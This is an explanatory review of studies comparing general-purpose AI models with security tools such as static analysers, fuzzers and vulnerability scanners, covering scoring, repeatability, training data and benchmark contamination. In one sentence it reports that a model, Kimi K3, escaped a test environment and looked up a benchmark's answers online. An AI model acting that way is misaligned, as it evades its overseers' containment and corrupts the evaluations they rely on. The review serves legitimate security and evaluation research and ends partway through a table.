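# Testing whether general-purpose AI models can replace specialised security tools

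## What would it mean for a general-purpose model to replace a security tool?

Computer security relies on specialised tools, programs that each perform one function, such as scanning code for flaws, guessing passwords or raising an alarm when an intruder enters a network. A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for broad use in language, code and reasoning rather than for any one security task. Since 2023 researchers have given such models the same tasks as the specialised tools, often with only written instructions and access to ordinary software, and compared their scores. The results matter to defenders, who would like better or cheaper tools, and to anyone worried about attackers, who use many of the same tools.

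Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, ran scanners and models over the same ten small C# projects, which contained 63 known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). The first project had five files and eight vulnerabilities. SonarQube, a widely used scanner with a fixed set of rules, took 40 seconds and reported six problems, four of them real. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received the same files in a single prompt with an instruction to act as a static code analysis engine. It took 13 seconds and reported thirteen problems, including all eight vulnerabilities.

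Over all ten projects the gap was wider still, with SonarQube finding 13 of the 63 vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 finding 55. But GPT-4.1 raised 19 false alarms, compared with SonarQube's 2. GPT-4.1 and the other two models in the study also named the right file but the wrong place in it every time. A person who checks each item can tolerate these errors, but they would probably make the model unsuitable for an automatic gate that blocks a software release on every alarm. Whether GPT-4.1 could replace SonarQube therefore depends on which of those jobs SonarQube was doing.

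### The tools and who uses them

A static analyser looks for flaws in code without running it. The simplest ones search for known dangerous functions. More elaborate ones trace data from where outside input enters the program to where it could do damage, such as a database query, and report any path that lacks a check. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, lists authentication problems, access control and insecure cryptography among the flaws that are hard for these tools to find. Developers run static analysers whenever code changes, and attackers can run them on any code they obtain.

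A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Some fuzzers alter valid inputs at random, while others build inputs from a formal description of the expected format. More advanced ones record which parts of the program each input reaches and aim later inputs at the parts not yet reached. A crash is hard evidence of a bug, and the developer gets the input that caused it. The method depends on volume. Google reported in 2017 that *OSS-Fuzz*, its free service for open-source software, was running 10 trillion test inputs a day. By May 2025 the service had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. Black and colleagues recommend fuzzing software before release because attackers fuzz too, and doing it first "denies malicious parties use of the very same tool".

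A dynamic scanner checks a running application from outside for known kinds of flaw, without needing its source code. It sends requests to a website, much as a browser would, and examines the replies for signs of a flaw, such as an error message that names an internal database table. Site owners use dynamic scanners, as do penetration testers, professionals who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Criminals use the same scanners on sites they have no permission to test.

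A password guesser tries candidate passwords until one works. A brute-force attack tries every combination up to some length, while a dictionary attack tries likely words and passwords from earlier leaks. Some guessers learn from leaked passwords which candidates to try first. A website can slow guessing by limiting the rate of login attempts, as NIST advises. But an attacker who has stolen the file of hashed passwords can test guesses on their own computer without that limit, so speed matters a great deal. Administrators also run guessers on their own users' passwords to find weak ones.

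An attack detector monitors network traffic, system logs or incoming files and raises an alarm when something looks hostile. One approach is to compare this data with signatures of known attacks. The other is to model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which can catch new attacks but causes more false alarms. Detectors are mainly defensive tools, though an attacker can test attacks against one to learn which it misses.

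These tools are dual use, meaning that the same capability can serve legitimate or harmful ends, depending on the user's permission and intent. A list of vulnerabilities, for example, is as useful for breaking into a system as for repairing it. General-purpose models are also dual use. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes their use by security researchers at Google and elsewhere, and draws on abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to describe their use by criminals and presumed state-backed groups.

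### How researchers score a tool or a model

Every accuracy figure depends on a ground truth, the list of correct answers against which researchers score both the tool and the model. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026), for example, compares scanners for "skills", the packages of instructions that people add to AI agents and that sometimes hide malicious commands. One scanner, Cisco's Skill Scanner, missed 7 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 harmless ones, out of a total of 60 harmless skills implied by the published rates.

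| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Harmless | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Total | 106 | 34 | 140 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are real: 73 / 106 = 0.69.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner reported: 73 / 80 = 0.91.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which sits closer to the lower of the two: here 0.79.
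- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scanner wrongly flagged: 33 / 60 = 0.55.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless samples that a tool flags, which people often confuse with the share of its alarms that are wrong. In this table, the scanner flagged 55% of the harmless samples, and 31% of its alarms were wrong (33 of 106). Papers label these measures inconsistently. Gnieciak and Szandala's "FP ratio" is the number of false alarms divided by all reports, while *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of harmless samples, as here.

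A poor scanner can still have a good F1. A program that flagged all 140 skills without looking at them would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.73, only a little below the real scanner's 0.79. Cisco's scanner had an F1 of 0.72 when run with a small language model, so on this measure it did no better than a program that flags everything. Flagging everything scores this well because more than half of the items in the test were malicious; where malicious items are rare, precision falls steeply. Recall alone is even more misleading. Dahiya and colleagues, who sell specialised security models, found that the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable code samples in their test, but it flagged 103 of the 150 samples, including 43% of the harmless ones.

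F1 also treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, though a buyer may consider one worse than the other. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) argue for a score called F3, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. On their collection of deliberately vulnerable Python applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads under F1, with 60.9 points against 52.4 for Kolega.Dev, a specialised scanner that Pellew and Raza make. Under F3, Kolega.Dev leads by 73.0 to 51.7. Their case for F3 is reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but the winner here depends on the score used, so a claim that one side won needs to name the score.

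The method of averaging can also change the result. In the C# comparison, Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser that combines rules with machine learning, has a mean F1 of 0.55, against 0.80 for GPT-4.1. That mean gives a project with one vulnerability the same weight as a project with thirteen, and Snyk Code scored zero on two of the smaller projects. Pooling the counts from all ten projects before calculating F1 raises Snyk Code's score to 0.70 and leaves GPT-4.1's at 0.80, so the model still leads, but by much less.

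### Parity, substitution and displacement

"Replace" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. Parity means the model scores the same as the tool on a test. Substitution means the model does the tool's job in a real workflow. Displacement means people stop using the tool.

Parity is the easiest to show. Researchers test the model and the tool on the same items, against the same ground truth, with a measure fixed in advance. But the result holds only for that test and that tool. In *ZeroFalse* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted a static analyser's real alerts from its false ones. Its F1 was 0.91 on a standard set of synthetic programs and 0.37 on real code. *PyFlow* (2026) compares static analysers on 120 small vulnerable Python programs. The best, PyFlow itself, found 103 of them (86%). Snyk found 71%, Semgrep 66%, and the rest less than 60%. A model that found 70% would roughly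 match Snyk but do clearly worse than PyFlow, so saying a model is "as good as a static analyser" means little without naming the analyser.

To replace a security tool, a general-purpose model needs to be more than accurate. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that success at the final task does not show whether a system used a practical amount of time and money.

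Speed depends heavily on the set-up. Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, ran three small open models on a gaming laptop against Bandit, a free scanner for Python. Bandit finished each project in well under a minute, while the models took one to four hours. In the C# study, GPT-4.1 ran in a data centre on a few thousand characters of code and was faster than SonarQube on every project. Neither result is much of a guide to speed in the other set-up, so a team would want times for its own code on the hardware it can afford.

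The price of a model run varies just as widely. Pellew and Raza put general-purpose models at between $8 and $136 per 100,000 lines of code. Checking the findings adds to the expense. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues for comparing the cost of the whole pipeline at a fixed level of quality. By that measure, a cheap model with many false alarms can cost more than an expensive one with few.

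Models and conventional scanners differ most in repeatability. A rule-based scanner produces the same list every time it runs on unchanged code. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. Of the 158 model findings that were also on the scanner's list, 134 appeared in all five runs. The models' other 161 findings were less consistent, with 80 appearing in only one run and 22 in all five. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which makes the scanner, and they used its output as the reference, so its perfect score shows that it is consistent, not that it is accurate.

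Tests by people who don't sell scanners also found that models' results vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) ran six models three times each on the code of four WordPress plugins with known flaws. Depending on the model, all three runs gave the same verdict in 50% to 95% of cases. Gemini was the most consistent, partly because it missed the same flaws each time. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that a system that uses a model to judge candidate flaws produced 243 different findings over ten runs. The number of findings per run hardly changed, but only 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in just one.

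How much inconsistency between runs matters depends on who is using the model. A developer will soon ignore a check that passes code one day and fails the same code the next. Someone hunting for a single unknown flaw can pay for more runs. Happe recounts how the researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux kernel, and 8 runs identified a vulnerability that nobody had reported. That rate would be far too low for a check that code must pass before release, but it was enough for finding a bug, provided that Heelan could tell the 8 good reports from the rest.

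Coverage also matters, both in how much of the material a system gets through and in which kinds of flaw it reaches. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 code collections in *RealVuln*, while Semgrep completed 25. Even systems that process everything may examine different things. *After the Party* (2026) reports results from a model-based scanner, a static analyser and the malware-checking service VirusTotal on 61,990 add-on skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. At least one of the scanners flagged 24,148 skills, and all three agreed on 446. The model-based scanner alone accounted for 15,874. Many of those may be false alarms, but the overlap is so small that replacing one scanner with another changes which skills are flagged.

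A real workflow also includes human work that the benchmark leaves out. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a common surprise with dynamic scanners, in which the scan finishes without error but the results omit everything behind the login page. The designers of these scanners assumed that a human operator would log in first and hand over the session. In that case, a model has to replace both the scanner and the operator's login step, and a test that starts after the login doesn't measure whether the model can do that step.

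To establish displacement, we need to know what teams run in practice, which licences they cancel, and whether they miss more flaws afterwards, none of which a benchmark can show. Gnieciak and Szandala recommend using models early in development and keeping rule-based scanners for the final checks. Tal and colleagues also recommend combining the two, which is unsurprising advice from a scanner vendor. Models can also displace scanners without matching their performance. Yohn and colleagues suggest that many individual developers and small or medium-sized teams have not fully integrated a static analyser into their workflow. If such a team already has a coding assistant in its editor, it may settle for the assistant's security review even where a dedicated scanner would do better. Conversely, if a customer or regulator requires a particular kind of scan, a team may keep its scanner however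 well models score.

### Why compare with a tool at all?

Researchers commonly measure a model's security skills in two other ways. One is to compare it with human experts on the same target. Dahiya and colleagues cite a 2025 study called ARTEMIS in which AI agents found 9 vulnerabilities and human penetration testers found 49. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many human testers there were, how long they had and how good they were. Experts are also expensive and scarce, and an expert who tests the same system again no longer comes to it fresh. The comparison is useful because experts do things no scanner does, such as noticing that a shop's refund procedure makes no sense, or combining three harmless-looking weaknesses into a serious one.

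The other way is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare what the groups achieve. This comes closest to the concern behind much of the policy debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes underground markets that lower the skill needed for an attack by selling ready-made AI tools, and Happe quotes Anthropic's finding that models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors". An uplift study can measure this effect, but it needs many participants, and its results depend on who they are and what they already know.

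A tool, by contrast, gives researchers a fixed standard that they can test against quickly and repeatedly. Anyone can download Bandit or Semgrep, pin the version, and compare it with next year's model on the same code. A scan takes seconds or minutes, so researchers can use hundreds of test items, where a trial with people might include only a handful. The comparison also matters in practice, because defenders already rely on these tools and attackers can already get them. Attackers' access is relevant to marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and knowledge allow.

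A fixed bar based on an existing tool is only as high as that tool's performance. Almost any model looks strong against a static analyser with poor recall, and no score against an analyser covers the flaws that analysers were never designed to find. The comparison also leaves out the skill needed to run the tool. Neef and colleagues note that the dynamic scanners Burp Suite and ZAP take significant expertise to configure and run well. In a benchmark, the researchers supply that expertise, so a model that only equals the scanner may still make its results available to someone who could not have set the scanner up.

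## What does "without task-specific training" rule out?

Researchers who compare a general-purpose model with a security tool often say the model had no task-specific training. Such training means changing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, using data chosen for the task being tested. Its absence rules out less than it seems to, because a model can get a lot of help while its weights stay fixed, and its ordinary training may already have included plenty of security material.

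### From a plain instruction to a specialist model

A plain instruction is the least help a model can have. Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, asked small open models to answer yes or no to whether a piece of C or C++ code contained a vulnerability. This is a zero-shot test, meaning the prompt has no worked examples. For a few-shot test, they put two solved examples before the same question. The examples had inconsistent effects. The F1 score of Google's Gemma-7B rose from 0.38 to 0.75, while that of Meta's CodeLlama-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

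A harness, the program that gives a model files, tools, steps and checks, can help much more. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on open-source code, it gave the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no specific instructions. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes the results as the model's "out-of-the-box" capabilities. That is a fair description of the weights, but because the model could run fuzzers, it can't be treated as a straightforward alternative to them.

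Some harnesses also build in an expert's method. Anthropic reports that models "not fine-tuned for cybersecurity" could carry out attacks on test networks of dozens of machines when they had a custom toolkit. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks without the toolkit, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*. The toolkit had therefore supplied part of the skill for the earlier models.

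Developers can change a model's weights as well as its harness. They can continue training a general model on a large body of security text, as Cisco did with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to make Foundation-Sec-8B. They can also train it on solved examples of the task being tested, as Sultana and colleagues did with thousands of labelled C and C++ functions.

| What the model gets | Change to the weights | Does "without task-specific training" hold? |
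|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction | None | Yes |
| Worked examples in the prompt | None | Yes, but the test is no longer zero-shot |
| A harness with general tools | None | Yes |
| A harness that encodes expert method | None | Yes, but an expert has done part of the work in advance |
| Further training on security data | Broad security knowledge | Only in a narrow sense, since the model is now a specialist |
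| Training on the task itself | Practice at the task | No |

The phrase is strictly false only in the last row, but it is already misleading in the row above, because most readers will take it to mean that the model had no special preparation in security.

Researchers draw the line in different places partly because they ask different questions. Sultana and colleagues separate prompting from training because a company deciding whether to collect thousands of labelled examples wants to know what training on the task adds. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ask whether a field's own data helps at all, and they call every kind of training on such data "domain-adapted". Someone worried about inexperienced attackers would draw the line earlier, at the expert harness, because a novice who can't train a model probably can't build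 a good harness either.

Google's Sec-Gemini v1 is hard to place on any of these scales. It combines the general Gemini model with Google's threat intelligence and a database of known vulnerabilities. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) lists it with OpenAI's o1 as a frontier model, but its access to Google's private security data gives it an advantage over any plain general-purpose model.

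### What ordinary training already contains

Developers train a large model in stages. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text and code. Later stages use smaller, more carefully chosen data, and often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Security material can enter at any stage. Public text includes textbooks, vulnerability reports and accounts of past attacks. Public code often comes with its history of changes. A change labelled as a security fix shows the flawed version next to the repaired one, which is very close to a solved example of a static analyser's task.

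In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Cisco researchers Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined public datasets that developers use in the later stages of training general models. They estimated that between 0.2% and 1.8% of the prompts were about security. Even these small shares can amount to thousands of prompts. One dataset, Tülu 3, had about 13,000 security prompts. By comparison, the makers of LilyCybersecurity, a dedicated security assistant, trained it on 22,000 conversations.

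They also searched training data for the questions and answers of common security tests. One dataset, Primus-Reasoning, contained between 75% and 92% of the items in a CTIBench task on the causes of vulnerabilities, depending on the search method. The dataset's makers had said that they built it from CTIBench tasks. Primus-Reasoning is a security dataset, however, and the team found no word-for-word copies of the test items in the two general datasets they searched, Tülu 3 and Alpaca.

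Paraphrases are harder to count. For another test, CyberMetric, an automatic similarity search matched 28% of the items to something in Tülu 3, but the figure fell to 0.6% when a language model checked the matches. Security texts share so much vocabulary that unrelated questions can look alike. Researchers with access to the full dataset can therefore still disagree about how much of a test a model has already seen.

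With a closed model, outsiders can't run these searches because the developer keeps the training data private. They can study only what the model does, and a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Developers can also publish a model's weights without disclosing its training data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its Kimi models, but *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the company's launch post for the newest one has no information on the training data. For most leading models, then, outsiders can't check a developer's claim that the model had no task-specific training.

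### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

The best-known statement of this kind came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They work for Anthropic and are among the few people in a position to know how the model was trained.

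Because of the word "explicitly", the statement does not rule out security text and code fixes in pre-training, which any model trained on public code will have seen. It also does not rule out security exercises within a broad set of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, as long as nobody added them to make the model good at hacking.

The April statement is also compatible with deliberate training in defence. Anthropic had assigned researchers to make the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, and CyberScoop quotes the company as including "basic penetration testing" in that work. The statement leaves open whether Mythos Preview's training included any of this. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. A developer could therefore train a model only to repair code, get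 a model that attacks code well, and truthfully say that it never trained the model for attacks.

None of this suggests the statement is false. If it is right, any company that improves its models at programming should expect them to get better at hacking too, whether or not it wants that.

### Why undiscovered flaws make a cleaner test

A published vulnerability usually comes with a description and a fix, and sometimes a full account of how to exploit it. If a model has read these, a test on that flaw partly measures memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs already published by others. They concentrated instead on zero-days, which are flaws that nobody had reported, because the model could not have memorised reports of them.

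Answers can leak through the internet as well as through memory. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Carlini and colleagues ran their searches in a container with no internet connection, which also prevents this kind of leak.

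When a test uses undiscovered flaws, there is no list of correct answers. Researchers can still measure precision by checking each report. For memory errors, they can use an oracle (an automatic check of whether a result is real) such as AddressSanitizer, which detects these errors as a program runs. But they can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

Recently published flaws are a compromise, since their answers are known but can't have been in older models' training data. This benefit shrinks with each new model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 vulnerabilities found in part of the Chrome browser after 2023. The training data for a model from late 2026 may include information about many of them.

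Even finding a zero-day shows only that the model did not reproduce a published answer. Its training data may have included thousands of similar flaws, or it may have been trained to find flaws in other programs through reinforcement learning. Programmers also copy code between projects, so a flaw unknown in one program may already be published for another. Testing on undiscovered flaws therefore addresses the problem of memorised test items, but it can't show whether anyone trained the model for the task.

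### What happened when Moonshot removed the security data

Removing the relevant data and training again is a more direct way to find out where a skill comes from. Moonshot did something close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the weights, and according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it did not want a freely available model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

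Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities during training. Maier reports that the company traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared versions trained with and without the security material on its own test, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit.

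| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The version with the security data scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released version, without that data, scored 47.7 points higher. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore remained after the data was removed. The effect of removing it looks larger when measured by the share of unsolved tasks, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

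The test was probably small, perhaps only 21 tasks, because all four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If so, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise from 7 tasks to 17.

This experiment partly supports the idea that hacking skill comes with general ability. It shows that a model can become good at writing exploits with little or no security data in the later stages of training, but not what would happen to a model that had never seen any. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it still had K3's original pre-training, including any security text in it. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material, and ordinary debugging tasks teach much of what an exploit writer needs.

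K3 shows that a model can be a capable programmer and still a rather poor exploit writer, which complicates the idea that exploit-writing skill simply follows general ability. On Moonshot's test of long coding tasks, K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%, a modest gain next to the jump on exploits. The Decoder reports that K3 had also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested its hacking skills.

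Small gains in reliability could produce a jump like the one from K3 to K3.1 Pro without any new security knowledge, because an exploit may need many steps in a row to work. If it takes ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed about 82% of the time. The published figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that was finally using the security knowledge from its pre-training. To distinguish the two, a developer would have to train a model from scratch with security material filtered out at every stage, which would be very expensive at this size.

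### General models against security-trained ones

Extra security training often improves small models a lot on narrow tasks, which suggests that general training hasn't already given them most of the skill. Sultana and colleagues trained ten open models, most with about 7 billion weights, to detect vulnerable functions. Training beat the zero-shot prompt for nine of the ten, and the best model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, rose from an F1 of 0.70 to 0.93. They call the advantage uniform in their abstract, but three models did better with one of the two prompts than with training.

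The zero-shot scores were also very low. The researchers had balanced their data so that half of the functions were vulnerable, which means a program that flags every function would have an F1 of 0.67. Eight of the ten models scored below that before training, and all ten equalled or beat it afterwards. Part of the gain may be specific to this dataset, since a model trained and tested on the same collection can learn patterns particular to it, including its labelling mistakes.

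Broader security training has given more mixed results. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that the chat version of Foundation-Sec-8B beat both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, a general model almost nine times its size, at matching vulnerabilities to their underlying weakness types. On CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, they call it only "competitive". Their accuracy figures for other models show the same split:

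| Model | Kind of training | Matching flaws to weakness types | CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.558 | 0.847 |
| Primus-merged | Security, on top of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.666 | 0.856 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 0.623 | 0.930 |

Security training made the small Llama model outperform the large one on the matching task but barely changed its score on general security knowledge, where model size mattered far more.

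Levi and colleagues, who all work for IBM, found a similar advantage for CyberPal 2.0, a family of security-trained models with 4 to 20 billion weights. On tasks such as matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to weakness types, the largest model came first and the smallest second, ahead of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Sec-Gemini v1. On questions about threat intelligence, Sec-Gemini v1 led and the IBM models came next. Part of IBM's training data is worked reasoning built from links between security records, which is close to practice at the matching task. The general models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the general-purpose models of late 2026.

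Cisco and IBM released their models openly, but both sell security products and have an interest in showing that specialised models are worth having. Dahiya and colleagues have the same interest, and their security-trained SuperIntel models did well in their own test.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada, who weren't testing a model of their own, asked Foundation-Sec-8B and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to sort six threats to 5G phone networks into the categories of a standard scheme called STRIDE. The best F1 was 0.69 for the ordinary model and 0.63 for the security-trained one. The ordinary model scored higher with three of the four matched prompt styles. The test involved only 36 yes-or-no decisions, of which the best ordinary run got 26 right and the best security-trained run 23, so it can't establish that security training does harm. But it does suggest that the benefit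 Cisco measured may not carry over to a task the training didn't target.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues suggest that security training may bring diminishing returns once a general model has absorbed enough security knowledge in pre-training. If so, the largest models should gain least from it. Moonshot came closest to testing this at full size when it removed the security data from the later training of a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Including that data added 9.5 points.

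## How can a comparison with a tool mislead?

A comparison can give a wrong answer even when nobody disputes what training the model had. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine common errors, such as cutting off long inputs or failing to identify the model precisely. Every paper contained at least one, and the papers discussed only about 16% of their own errors. They date from 2023 and 2024, but similar problems appear in studies from 2026. Yohn and colleagues compared small open models with the Python scanner Bandit, and published enough detail for others to check their conclusion.

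### Three small models against Bandit

Yohn and colleagues wrote a simple harness called Snitch, which gives a model one Python file at a time and a fixed prompt to act as a security expert and report any problems. They used it to test Google's gemma3, Meta's llama3.1 and Alibaba's qwen2.5 on three open-source projects with a total of 224 files and about 102,000 lines of code. The projects were Beaverhabits, a habit tracker; Fail2ban, which blocks computers after repeated failed logins; and Yum, a retired package manager for Linux.

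They also ran Bandit on the same files and used its medium- and high-severity findings as the list that each model should reproduce. A full match earned one point. A partial match, which only required the model to flag the right file as having some problem, earned half a point. Recall was the number of points divided by the number of Bandit findings. The published recall figures imply these scores:

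| Project | Bandit's medium and high findings | gemma3 | llama3.1 | qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaverhabits | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fail2ban | 37 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yum | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Recall never exceeded 0.25. The team concluded that the results "refute the notion" that a modern open-source agent of this kind is currently suitable for static analysis under realistic conditions.

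That 0.25 is one match out of four, so one more match would have doubled it. Over all 41 findings, the models' recall was between 2% and 5%, well below the headline figure. On Yum, Bandit found nothing of medium or high severity, so recall there is zero divided by zero. The published table lists it as 0.00 and includes it in an overall score, which lowers the models' result even though Bandit had no such findings for them to match.

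The false positive figures have problems too. They range from 49% to 90% in the paper's text but from 14% to 89% in its table, where qwen2.5 is below 49% on all three projects. Each figure is the share of a model's reports not matching Bandit's that a human reviewer judged clearly wrong. This differs from the usual false positive rate, which requires a count of harmless items. For qwen2.5 on Fail2ban, the 14% is about 3 of 21 unmatched reports. The other 18 or so didn't count in the model's favour, although the reviewers had not judged them clearly wrong.

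### A scanner's output as the ground truth

Using Bandit's output as the reference distorts the scores. A model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that Bandit missed, and if Bandit raised a false alarm, a model that correctly reported nothing is marked as missing a flaw. Yohn and colleagues list several plausible findings that Bandit did not report, including a possible injection flaw in a core part of Beaverhabits. They call these unverifiable because "our source of truth did not register the issues", but a security expert could have checked them by reading the code or trying to trigger the flaws.

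Bandit may miss many security flaws. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Python programs and used security tests to find those that worked but were insecure. On one set of 140 tasks, Bandit and Semgrep flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs. That is close to a worst case, since the researchers chose the set partly because scanners rarely raise alerts on it. In a set of web server tasks, the most common Semgrep alert was a false alarm about a network setting that the specification required.

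In their main experiment, Lunghi and colleagues gave models an analyser's alerts while the models wrote code. On tasks chosen to trigger alerts, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When they graded the same programs with an independent judge, a model they had validated against human reviewers, security improved significantly in only 2 of the 12.

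The Snyk study has the same weakness because it also took a scanner's output as its reference. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and two of their cases show why it matters. In one small application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker alter a database query, but Snyk Code did not. The program put an identifier straight into the query, and the team thinks their product probably missed a real flaw. In another application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection where Snyk Code reported none, but the models were wrong because the function only logged the query and returned an empty list. The scoring treated both as unmatched findings, and only reading the code could tell them apart. The second case also shows that a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

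Some of the Bandit study's findings don't depend on the comparison with Bandit. The models often gave file names and line numbers that didn't exist. They also flagged licence text and comments as errors, and treated a standard constant for the day Monday as a hard-coded secret. Developers can do little with a report about a file that doesn't exist, so these errors are good evidence that the three models, run through Snitch, could not replace Bandit.

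The comparison is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models as a whole, partly because the harness may have limited the models tested. The prompt asked for the results on each file as one record, with one location, one problem and one fix. The models may have taken this as a limit of one finding per file. None of them produced more reports than a project had files, while Bandit reported 146 issues in the 71 files of Beaverhabits.

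The models may also have received only part of some files. They ran through Ollama, which runs models on one's own computer. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default limit on graphics cards with less than 24 GB of memory is about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and coding tools need at least 64,000. Yohn and colleagues used a 12 GB card and don't report the setting. Their files averaged 455 lines, and those in Yum about 800. At roughly ten tokens a line, an average file would exceed the default limit. The team does mention a limited context window as a cause of errors, and concedes that its design may have been "far too naïve to support strong conclusions".

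A model can't find a flaw in code that was cut off because the input exceeded the model's token limit. Evertz and colleagues found that this truncation affected, or probably affected, a third of the papers they reviewed. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, 8 used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens. In three widely used collections of vulnerable functions, about half of the functions were longer than that.

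### What happens when flaws are rare

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of examined items that have real flaws. In the test by Dahiya and colleagues, where 78 of the 150 functions were flawed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall of 92% and false positive rate of 43.1% gave a precision of 70%. Most functions in a real project are harmless, so the same recall and false positive rate would give a lower precision there.

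Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and 100 of them are flawed. With the same recall, Sonnet 4.6 would find about 92 of the 100. With the same false positive rate, it would also flag about 4,267 of the 9,900 harmless functions. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even though the model is exactly as good at telling flawed functions from harmless ones as it was in the test. In general, for recall R, false positive rate F and base rate B:

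precision = RB / (RB + F(1 − B))

The table applies this to three of the eight models in the study:

| Model | Flaws found, of 78 | False alarms, of 72 | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of functions are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 70% | 2% |
| Codex 5.3 (OpenAI) | 64 | 11 | 85% | 5% |
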